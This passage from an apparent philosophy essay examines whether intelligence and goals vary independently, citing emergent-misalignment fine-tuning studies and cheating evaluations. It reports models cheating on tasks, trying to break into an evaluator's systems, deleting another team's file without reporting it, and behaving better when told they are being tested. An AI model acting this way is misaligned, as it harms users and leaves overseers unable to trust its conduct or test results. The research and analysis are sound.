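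### Intelligence as an explication

If no fact makes one of these definitions the correct one, we need another way to choose between them. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) proposes using explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one made for a stated purpose. Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who developed this method, thought we should ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than the alternatives. He thought it made no sense to ask whether it was right or wrong.

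Carnap had four criteria for a new concept that replaces an old one. It should be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place in most cases, exact, fruitful (which for a scientific concept means that it helps people state general laws), and simple. One of his examples is "fish", which people once used for whales and seals as well. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded these animals, giving up some similarity to ordinary usage because the new concept was more fruitful. But there are limits to how much similarity we can give up. Chen points out that we could define intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, and no amount of exactness would make that acceptable.

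By these criteria, universal intelligence is fairly simple, and it is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. It has also been fruitful in producing theorems, although some of the most striking are about its defects. Optimization power is simpler still, but the village idiot's bank account shows that it is not very similar to the everyday concept. Chollet's measure is probably the most similar, since we tend to call people intelligent when they learn quickly. ARC Prize has turned it into a working test, but the gap between the two harnesses shows how much a tester has to specify to make it exact.

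Chen compares six kinds of definition and prefers one on which intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The poisoner is good at both if we count her victim's death as a benefit. Anyone who uses this definition needs a standard for what counts as a benefit, and the agent's standard may differ from the tester's, as it does in Legg and Hutter's framework.

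Chen wants a single concept of intelligence that applies to both people and machines, so that "more intelligent" means the same when we compare two people as when we compare two AI systems. Carnap's work on probability is a reason to doubt that one concept will be enough. He found that people who disagreed about the meaning of "probability" were often talking about different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He thought both concepts were useful and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may be similar. Bostrom wants a word for skill at achieving goals, while Müller and Cannon want one that also covers reflecting on those goals. Each could be a satisfactory explication, as long as nobody switches between them mid-argument.

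Treating intelligence this way moves some of the disagreement about values from the definition to its purpose. Chen judges definitions by how well they serve scientific progress, but a definition that helps researchers may be a poor guide for a school deciding which children need extra help. A critic who accepts Carnap's method can no longer object that Legg and Hutter have got intelligence wrong, but she can still object that a measure is unsuitable for the decisions people use it to make, and her reasons may well be moral.

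## Whether the orthogonality thesis fails if intelligence is a thick concept

Suppose the critics are right that intelligence is a thick concept. To show that the orthogonality thesis is therefore false, they need an argument like this one:

1. Intelligence is a thick concept, so calling an agent intelligent involves values.
2. If calling an agent intelligent involves values, a highly intelligent agent cannot have just any final goal.
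3. Therefore the orthogonality thesis is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but thickness alone is no reason to accept premise 2. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li mention health as another thick concept, because it describes an organism's condition and also evaluates how desirable that condition is. Yet more or less any level of health could go with more or less any final goal, and some tyrants have stayed very healthy into old age. The few exceptions, such as a wish to starve, are like the case of an intelligent mind that wants to be stupid.

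### The missing premises

The premise the critic has to add depends on how intelligence is supposed to involve values. If calling someone intelligent praises them, the missing premise is that anyone whose skill deserves praise has praiseworthy aims, and the brilliant poisoner is a counterexample. The critic could reply that a skill deserves praise only when someone uses it well, but then a prisoner who plans a clever escape would not count as intelligent if he escapes in order to kill somebody, even though he climbs the same wall in the same way.

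If values enter the concept of intelligence through people's choice of which abilities count, the critic must assume that an agent with those abilities shares those people's values. Judges at a sheepdog trial might give points for moving the flock calmly because farmers lose money when sheep panic, but the winning dog doesn't share the concern about money. Developers may train a system on whatever a test rewards, and the training may affect its goals, but that would be a fact about training, not about the concept of intelligence.

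If calling an agent intelligent partly meant approving of its goals, that would support premise 2 directly, but intelligence can be a thick concept without including decent goals. Kindness and courage are both thick, yet kindness requires a certain motive, since a person who helps others only for money isn't being kind, while courage can serve almost any motive. The critic therefore needs a separate argument that intelligence is like kindness in this respect.

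The critic could instead define intelligence to include decent goals. The orthogonality thesis would then be false by definition, but this would not make anyone safer because, as Yudkowsky argues, a paperclip maximizer can do the same things whatever we call it. Bostrom already offers a more neutral term, "optimization process", for a powerful system whose workings are very unlike ours.

If any agent with enough ability would in fact come to have good goals, the orthogonality thesis would face a serious problem. But the problem would be just as serious if "intelligent" were a purely descriptive word, because it comes from a claim about agents, not from the definition of "intelligent".

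### Banning the word "intelligence"

A dispute that a definition can settle so easily may be about words. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. People who argue about this agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment and disagree only about what "go round" means.

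Most disputes are harder to diagnose, so Chalmers proposes a test. We ban the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence that the two sides still disagree about, where knowing whether it is true would settle at least part of the original dispute. If we find one, the two sides were not arguing only about words. People who disagree about free will, for example, may still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible if earlier causes determine every action. If the dispute is about whether Pluto is a planet, the two sides may find that they disagree only about how astronomers should use the word "planet", and Chalmers doesn't count disagreements of that kind.

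When each side has its own definition, we can also number them. Intelligence<sub>1</sub> is skill at achieving goals, and intelligence<sub>2</sub> is that skill together with good judgment about which goals to have. Bostrom could accept that intelligence<sub>2</sub> excludes some goals. The two sides may still disagree about intelligence<sub>1</sub>, and that disagreement is worth having. Chalmers thinks it matters little which concept is the real one, unless we are interested in the word itself.

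If we ban "intelligence", along with "clever", "smart" and "rational", we can restate the orthogonality thesis like this:

> More or less any ability to bring about outcomes across a listed set of domains could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

The list might include engineering, medicine, persuasion, military planning and breaking into computers. An agent has an ability in this sense if it would succeed when success served its goal. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care about malaria, but it has the ability to find a cure if it would find one when offered enough paperclips.

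The table shows what remains of five complaints about the orthogonality thesis when nobody can use the word.

| Critic | Complaint | What is left to disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li | "Intelligent" is a term of praise | Nothing about what agents can do or want |
| Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li | Values decide which abilities count | Which domains should be on the list |
| Mitchell | A machine that ruined the world for a simple task would not be truly intelligent | Whether a machine with these abilities could understand what people meant and not care |
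| Müller and Cannon | General intelligence includes reflecting on goals | Whether an agent with these abilities would give up a bad goal |
| Heylighen | An agent needs values to think effectively | Whether an agent with one overriding goal could acquire these abilities |

The complaints from Mitchell, Müller and Cannon, and Heylighen still raise real disagreements about what able agents would want. If any of them is right, the restated thesis faces a problem too. But they can make their case without the word "intelligence", so their objections don't depend on whether the word is thick. The disagreement about which domains to list is also real, and may be moral, but it doesn't affect the thesis, which is meant to hold whichever domains we choose.

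A critic who believes in inseparability might object that the ban removes what is in dispute, because no other word combines the same praise with the same description. Chalmers allows that a language may sometimes lack other words for stating a dispute. If "good" were our only moral word, banning it would leave us unable to state a moral disagreement that we might still have. He expects such cases to be rare in English and to involve only very basic concepts. "Intelligent" is probably not one of them, because we have so many other words for thinking. The critic who says that a superintelligent machine would not turn us into paperclips is also predicting what the machine would do, which we can describe without the word "intelligent".

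A more practical worry is that the replacement may be vaguer than the word "intelligence". Chalmers faced this objection after a talk on machines that design better machines. He said his argument depended only on a quantity "G" connected with various cognitive capacities, not on intelligence. Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, replied that Chalmers had not specified the quantity, the capacities or the mathematical function supposed to connect them. This criticism is fair. For the orthogonality thesis, a list of domains specifies the capacities but not how to combine them into one quantity.

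### Profiles instead of levels

The lack of a single quantity gives the critic a much better argument. The original thesis is about "any level of intelligence", so it assumes intelligence comes in levels. But if machine A is better at engineering and machine B is better at persuasion, which ranks higher depends on how we weight their abilities, as it does with universal intelligence. Unless one weighting is correct, there is no fact about which machine is more intelligent, and we can't place them both on Bostrom's graph.

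The critic seems to be right about this, but we can restate the thesis without levels. Let an agent's profile be the list of its scores, one for each domain. The thesis then says that if a profile is possible at all, it is possible with more or less any final goal:

> For every profile *p* that some possible agent has, and more or less every final goal *g*, some possible agent has both *p* and *g*.

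According to the orthogonality thesis, systems A and B could each have existed with the goal of making paperclips. We can understand this claim without combining engineering and persuasion skills into a single score. We can also keep comparisons that don't depend on how we weight those skills, like the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4.

This version could still be false. It implies that a machine could be better than every human at engineering, medicine and persuasion without caring about any of us. To refute it, a critic would have to find profiles that a wide range of goals would rule out. For example, it would count against this version if nobody who enjoyed other people's pain could become a first-rate surgeon.

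The critic can raise the same problem within a single domain, because a single score for persuasion has to weigh persuading a jury against selling a car. We can avoid this by replacing the scores with a list of specific tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, such as persuading at least 60 of 100 voters to change their minds. Ten tasks give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations of success and failure. Some will be impossible for any agent, because one task may require the skills needed for another. The orthogonality thesis is then that an agent's final goal makes hardly any difference to which combinations are possible.

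The tasks on the list should describe results and leave out motives, or we will have put goals back into the definition of ability. For example, if one task is to visit a sick friend purely for the friend's sake, a paperclip maximizer will fail it. Even then, some results may depend on motives. In Miller and colleagues' example, Alice won't trust an AI's promises unless she can see that it hates breaking them. Gaining the trust of people who can read its goals is a result, but an AI with certain goals can't achieve it. This exception is small as long as people can't reliably read a machine's goals.

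Giving up levels of intelligence also makes things harder for people who warn about AI, because "superintelligence" no longer names a single point on a scale. They have to say which abilities would be dangerous and whether those abilities are likely to occur together. This may be an improvement, because a machine that was superhuman at persuasion and hacking could do enormous damage even if it was bad at writing poetry, and an average over all its abilities might hide this.

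### An outsider who has to use our words

The other good argument for the critic comes from words like "cruel", "fair" and "disrespectful". A machine that deals with people has to foresee when they will use such words. But if McDowell and others are right that thick concepts are shapeless, no pattern in the neutral facts will tell it. The critic can then argue as follows:

1. To be highly skilled at dealing with people, an agent must be able to apply their thick words correctly in new cases.
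2. Only an agent that shares people's values can do this.
3. Therefore an agent that doesn't share people's values can't be highly skilled at dealing with people.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer wants to build a factory next to a war cemetery and needs the town's permission. It knows that the townspeople accepted a café there and thought a car wash would be disrespectful. Whether they would accept a factory with a memorial garden depends on what they think the living owe the dead. According to the critic, a machine that doesn't think it owes the dead anything could only guess their decision.

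This argument would work equally well if "intelligent" were purely descriptive, because it depends on the thickness of other words. It still threatens the orthogonality thesis, because if it succeeded, agents with inhuman values could not have some profiles of ability, including those that make a manipulative machine dangerous.

Premise 1 is plausible, but Williams gives a good reason to doubt premise 2. He agrees that we may be unable to replace a thick concept with a neutral description, but he thinks an insightful observer can learn to anticipate how a community will use the concept "without actually sharing the values of the people who use it". The observer can even join in their discussions, as he might with their ideas about witchcraft, without making the concept his own.

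Williams compares this to school slang. Suppose pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and only members of the school are allowed to use the name. An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer that needs to predict the townspeople's vote could know that they would call a design disrespectful, and that they would be applying their own concept correctly, without thinking in those terms for its own purposes. Using the concept sincerely wouldn't help it predict the vote.

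People who have lost their old values are in a similar position. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (Moore 2003) explains that they may no longer be able to make judgments with a thick concept but can still understand it, as a historian or an anthropologist can. Someone who has left a strict church may know exactly which jokes would shock her former congregation. But the paperclip maximizer never shared our values, so the historian is a better comparison. She can learn whom a seventeenth-century village would have suspected of witchcraft without ever having believed in witches.

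### How much the reply concedes

But Williams's observer is not completely detached. He has to grasp the point of the concept in imagination, and he "cannot stand quite outside the evaluative interests of the community". The school slang is an easier case because the outsider has his own name for the building. With a thick concept, he may have no independent way to pick out the same things, so he has to follow the interest that guides the concept's users.

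Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, distinguishes appreciating the point of a concept from sincerely holding the evaluation it expresses. He imagines a community with the concept "schmaboo", which is like "taboo" except that it applies only to what physically disabled people do, and never after dark. An anthropologist may find this concept appalling and still learn to use the word, because she already has concepts such as taboo, blame and limits, and can use imagination or pretence to get from these to schmaboo.

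But Kirchin doubts that she could do it with purely descriptive concepts like "chair" and "left". An insider might help her list everything that is schmaboo, but once the insider had gone, she would have no confidence about new cases. If Kirchin is right, an agent needs evaluative concepts of its own to become really good at understanding people. A machine without any might be excellent at engineering but very bad at politics.

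A paperclip maximizer may or may not have enough evaluative concepts. It would constantly evaluate things, judging some plans reckless and some suppliers unreliable. It is unclear whether it could get from those judgments to an idea of what people owe the dead, and Williams and Kirchin are both writing about human observers. The machine could also ask people. Kirchin's insider eventually leaves, but a rich paperclip maximizer could keep paying an insider to stay.

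If a paperclip maximizer really would be at a disadvantage, Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false for this goal, because wanting only paperclips would make some tasks harder. Bostrom's version could survive, since it allows for exceptions and doesn't say that every goal is equally convenient. The disadvantage wouldn't give us much comfort, though, because people with terrible goals are often able to take up someone else's point of view. A blackmailer, for example, needs a fine sense of what his victims would be ashamed of. So the argument could rule out the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is strange, without ruling out agents whose goals are bad.

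To rule out both, the critic would have to show that nobody can understand an evaluation without accepting it. Kirchin discusses and rejects a position of this kind, which he associates with Hurley and Donald Davidson. It would be very hard to defend, because we often understand exactly why a snob despises someone and still think he is wrong to.

Premise 2 also implies, awkwardly, that a language model that reliably recognizes new cases of cruelty must care about cruelty, because only an agent that shares our values could apply the word correctly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that successful outputs in moral scenarios don't show that a model has the understanding or concern that normally lies behind a person's moral judgment. Models may still have such concern, so we can't yet cite them as outsiders who apply our thick words correctly without sharing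 our values. But the critic can't treat their success as proof of shared values without assuming premise 2.

A machine might also succeed by finding a neutral pattern that philosophers have missed. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the concept would not be shapeless, and the critic would lose the reason for premise 2. The critic therefore has to show that machines without human values would keep getting new cases wrong, however much they learned about us, and the argument from shapelessness doesn't show this.

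### The force of the word "superintelligence"

Thickness does affect how people react to claims about AI. Chalmers points out that philosophers can distinguish several senses of "torture" or "terrorism", but that the words still influence people in politics. If a community decides that an act counts as torture, its attitude to the act may change completely. The word "superintelligence" has a similar influence, but it mostly makes things sound better.

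In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which give a word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. Bostrom's definition of intelligence can have this effect even though he doesn't intend it. A minister who values intelligence is likely to welcome the news that a company is about to create far more of it than the world has ever seen. If she heard instead that the company was about to create far more skill at achieving goals, she would probably ask whose goals.

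The critic's definition is persuasive in the opposite direction. People who hear that a paperclip maximizer "isn't really intelligent" may make the serious mistake of concluding that they could easily outwit it.

The choice of word can also have legal consequences. Chalmers notes that we often have to settle what a word means to decide whether someone has broken a law or a contract, and that the answer can matter a great deal to the people involved. Suppose a country bans developing superintelligence without defining it. A company could argue in court that its machine is not superintelligent because it has no wisdom, and cite several philosophers in support. The legislators would do better to list the abilities that worry them.

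## Whether ability and goals vary independently in trained AI models

If every highly capable AI model behaved well, we would learn a lot about how developers train models but very little about whether a capable model with terrible goals is possible. Similarly, every airliner in service has seat belts, but a plane doesn't need them to fly. Myers and Everett point out that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality in practice.

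Data about trained models can't settle what "intelligent" means either. They bear on two versions of the thesis set out earlier: the claim that AI systems will often have goals at odds with ours, and Yudkowsky's strong form, on which an agent's goal causes no difficulties beyond those of achieving it. The evidence is also indirect, because researchers observe what a model does and must infer its goals. A model that breaks the rules of a test may be aiming for a high score, or it may have misunderstood the rules.

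### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but that different agents can still end up with different values. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

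She understands the strong form as the claim that the shortest program for an agent should be about as long as the shortest programs for its intelligence and its goal combined. But a goal can reuse concepts that the agent needs anyway. Suppose one goal takes 100 bits to specify from scratch, while another takes only 20 because the agent already has the right concepts. If each extra bit halves the chance of arriving at a program, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments, the agent is 2<sup>80</sup> times more likely to have the second goal. Nobody builds AI by choosing programs at random, so we shouldn't take the number literally. But the example shows how two goals could both be possible for a given mind while one is far more natural.

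An agent's concepts also change as it learns. "Paperclip" is a useful concept for an agent about as intelligent as a human, but Taylor thinks it becomes less natural for one that understands the world through much deeper physics. That agent would have to translate its old goal into its new concepts, and she knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this. People seem to manage it in ordinary cases. For example, they still wanted tables after learning that tables are mostly empty space. Borderline cases are harder. A paperclip maximizer that could build things atom by atom would have to decide whether a paperclip too small to hold paper still counts, and its answer might depend on how its thinking had developed.

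She also argues that highly intelligent agents will tend to avoid inconsistent preferences that others can exploit. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with, a few pence poorer. Agents with little intelligence can't work out all the consequences of their preferences, so they can't make them fully consistent. If she is right, intelligence and values are not completely independent. But like the case of the man who ignores future Tuesdays, this argument doesn't count against bad preferences that are consistent.

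Taylor also argues that we can't always tell an agent's values from its beliefs. Ann thinks rain is as likely as not. Getting wet would cost her 10 units of happiness, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day would cost her 4. Ben thinks the chance of rain is two in three, but getting wet would cost him only 5. The expected costs are:

| | Taking the umbrella | Leaving it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | 1/2 × 10 = 5 |
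| Ben | 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 | 2/3 × 5 = 3.33 |

Both options are two-thirds as bad for Ben as for Ann, so he will make the same choice, and nobody could tell from their choices which of them minds the rain more. Taylor reasons that because beliefs obviously change with intelligence, and different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice, values probably change with intelligence too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. It doesn't show that Ann would mind the rain less if she were cleverer, but it does show that behaviour alone may not reveal a model's goals, which is a problem for every experiment described below.

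Her model of a thinker with limited resources is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. It can settle on any of many different probabilities for statements that can't be proved or disproved from its axioms, much as an agent might have any of many different goals. But it keeps adjusting those probabilities to fit its other beliefs, so no part of it stays fixed while the rest learns. It is less clear whether final goals behave like this, because an agent has a reason to bring its beliefs into line with the evidence but may have no similar reason to revise what it wants.

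Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which is nearly diagonal, although she admits that it is unclear what question she is answering. Even a small angle could matter a great deal, just as a ship that sails 3 degrees off course for 1,000 kilometres misses its port by about 52 kilometres. In a comment on her post, Wei Dai argues that alignment is as important as ever as long as superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours. He seems right, and Taylor herself says that obliqueness doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be morally good.

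### The argument from selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, draws on the philosopher Nick Land to argue that values change in a particular direction. It grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but disputes that realistic training, self-modification and competition would be likely to produce one.

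According to the post, an agent that wants only paperclips has to do extra work to keep that goal. It has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, go on caring about paperclips after finding out that this goal was an accident of training, and resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Agents that value intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake don't have to do this work, so the post argues that they will outcompete it over time.

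A small handicap can matter if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose one group of agents grows by 10% each round and another, slowed by its pursuit of paperclips, grows by 9.9%. If they start out equal, the first group will be about 2.5 times as large after 1,000 rounds and about 9,000 times as large after 10,000. But the argument holds only if there are many rounds, neither group can eliminate the other early, and the handicap is real. The handicap may not exist, because a paperclip maximizer could value intelligence as a means and invest in it just as heavily. The post accepts this possibility but doubts that the agent's motives would survive long reflection and unforeseen changes.

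It is also unclear whether selection favours intelligence. One commenter points out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggests that small programs that copy themselves using few resources and mutate quickly might outcompete very smart ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply is fair for ants but less convincing for programs, which could adapt much faster.

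The post gives more weight to the possibility that an agent with a petty goal, such as making paperclips, could win early and prevent anyone else from competing. It replies that even an agent with no rivals would need intelligence to police its descendants and anticipate new threats. That is true, but needing intelligence does not give the agent a reason to abandon its goal.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only a tendency under selection, which is compatible with Bostrom's claim about what is possible. It also offers little comfort, because the goal that would win out is ever greater intelligence, which could be as bad for us as the goal of making paperclips. The argument is most useful as a prediction. The author would count as evidence against it increasingly capable models that kept their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts, or self-modifying systems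 that protected arbitrary goals without coming to care more about keeping their options open.

Today's models are only a weak test of this, because developers and customers do most of the selecting. They keep the models that are useful and don't cause too much trouble, which is very different selection pressure from machines competing to survive.

### Training that makes a model behave worse

A more direct way to test whether ability and goals vary independently is to change a model's conduct and see whether its ability changes too. Jan Betley and colleagues changed the conduct of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used only examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or calling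 for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured ability as well. They fine-tuned eight models, whose weights anyone can download, on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, which gave them 104 fine-tuned models. They then tested each one for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, leaving out any questions on the subject of its training. Two other language models scored the answers. For each behaviour they calculated

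shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. If a model deceived in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the shift would be 0.17 ÷ 0.40 = 0.425. They measured ability with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
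|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Average ability changed by less than two points in six of the eight models, and rose slightly in five of those six. Five of the six also behaved noticeably worse. Ordinary side effects of fine-tuning don't explain this, because behaviour hardly changed when Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with good answers.

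The falls in coherence are a reason for caution. Domingues and colleagues scored behaviour only in coherent answers, and Qwen3-8B's share of these fell by 26.5 percentage points, so its later scores come from a smaller and possibly unusual sample. A model that gives incoherent answers more often has also lost an ability, even if it can still do arithmetic. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case of behaviour changing separately from ability. It became much more deceptive while its ability and coherence stayed almost the same, although its other behaviour changed little.

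Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size, given in billions of parameters at the end of its name, and its average shift. If greater ability protected models from bad influences, we might expect larger models to shift less. The two newest models shifted least, which might reflect greater ability, better safety training or something else about how developers made them. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture.

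Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero across these eight models on the eight questions researchers have usually used to detect emergent misalignment, though it did increase discrimination. Other datasets produce more misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport. When asked 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

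These results support the view that ability and conduct are independent in practice, at least in models of this size. A short course of training can make a model much more willing to do harm while leaving it about as good at science and arithmetic as before. But the results also fit Taylor's view that minds don't divide neatly into parts. If a model's values were independent of one another, training it on bad medical advice should have affected only its medical advice. Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. One explanation is that the training strengthens a villainous persona that the model had already learned. In that case, the training may have changed something closer to a role than a final goal, though a user who follows the model's advice will come to the same harm.

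"Aligned", like "intelligent", may not describe a single scale. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Two models can therefore look equally misaligned when one has mainly become deceptive and the other mainly prejudiced.

### Which models cheat

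Unlike fine-tuning experiments, which create bad conduct on purpose, tests for cheating examine models as their developers release them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how models behaved in July 2026 when asked to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and the reported rates are probably too low because an automated monitor was used to detect forbidden or out-of-scope actions. One model, given a task that a mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

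AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including those for three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (14.1%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%). Differences this small could easily be due to chance. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect how often a model cheats.

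That conclusion is reasonable, but the lack of a trend doesn't prove that ability has no effect. A more capable model may be better at finding shortcuts, but its developers may also have worked harder to train it not to use them. If the two effects were about equally strong, the rate would stay flat even though ability mattered.

The differences are much larger in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато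 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, is the source for the highest rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
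| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models also differ greatly in ability, and the one that cheated least is among the most capable, so this range alone doesn't show that ability and good conduct are independent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed every test in AISI's hardest simulation of an attack on a company network, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed them all. Someone who saw only the top and bottom of the table might conclude that more capable models are more honest.

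Who trained the model seems a better explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates. According to InternetUA, downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can't be downloaded, cheated even more. A comparison between companies can't separate ability from training, because the same companies may be good at both making models capable and training them not to cheat. To separate the two, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with and without the same safety training and measure how often each one cheats.

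A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher's LessWrong post, describes putting two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling the models, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed the older Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a single environment. But if they hold up, a more capable model can behave better in tests because it understands its situation better, without any change in its goals.

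The comparison also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's results, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on the benchmark that peralice helped develop.

### Whether more capable models come to share human values

Some evidence suggests that values change with ability. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that as language models get larger, their preferences become more coherent and more alike. Taylor's argument about consistency predicts the greater coherence, but coherence doesn't show whether the preferences are good. The growing similarity is more interesting because it looks like the convergence that believers in diagonality expect.

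But developers train large models on much of the same human writing and then use similar methods to make them helpful and harmless. Their shared goals may come from this training rather than from their ability. The evidence that ability leads to those goals would be much stronger if large models trained on very different material, or tested before any safety training, had the same goals.

Heylighen would expect language models to have human values even without safety training, because they learn from human writing. But human writing includes fraudsters' scripts and calls for genocide as well as kindness, and a model that learns from all of it can presumably learn to produce either. A small dataset can easily bring out harmful behavior in a model, which suggests that the model had already learned some of our worse values along with the better ones.

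Heylighen also argues that a language model has no goals of its own, because its goals come from its users' prompts. If so, ability and goals are even more independent than Bostrom claimed, since the same model could help a charity and then a fraudster. *Orthogonality is Expensive* calls this orthogonality at runtime. In practice, developers train models to refuse to help with fraud, so training partly determines how far a model's goals depend on its user.

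Other studies compare models' moral judgements with people's. Myers and Everett cite work by Kazuhiro Takemoto and a colleague, published in 2025 and 2026, as evidence that more capable current models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate effort, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers and paying testers to look for failures. They add that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. This explanation is plausible and has some support from the fine-tuning experiments, but their own study was of people's beliefs about machines and didn't test it.

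A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve motives, is that agreeing with people's moral judgements depends partly on predicting what they will say, and more capable models are better at prediction. Dung distinguishes moral reasoning from moral motivation, and studies of this kind measure only moral reasoning.

AISI's tests could still help to assess the outsider argument, which says that only an agent that shares our values can reliably apply words like "cruel" and "disrespectful" to new cases. "Cheating" is a word of this kind, since it both describes breaking the rules for advantage and condemns it. In some of the tests, a model wrote in its reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, then took the action. The model seems able to use the word without being moved by it.

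The example isn't decisive, because people who value honesty sometimes cheat too. The models' grasp of the word was also unreliable. When AISI asked them afterwards about what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described forbidden actions as allowed. They may have misunderstood the rules or been making excuses.

Emergent misalignment offers a better test, because researchers can compare the same model before and after its conduct gets worse. They could ask both versions to predict which new cases people would call cruel, unfair or dishonest. If the misaligned version did just as well, that would be strong evidence that a system can apply moral words as we do without being guided by the values behind them. If it did much worse while its arithmetic ability stayed the same, Railton's suggestion that moral understanding and moral concern develop together would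 look more plausible, at least for language models.

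## Measuring capability separately from alignment

Domingues and colleagues tested a model's honesty and its arithmetic separately, so they could tell that fine-tuning had made it more deceptive without making it worse at arithmetic. If they had given it a single score for overall quality, a lower score could have meant that the model had become either less able or less honest.

People who work on AI safety therefore want to measure a model's capability and, separately, its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in her town, and her neighbours sleep well because she doesn't. Deliberate harm requires both, so in the simplest case we can multiply them:

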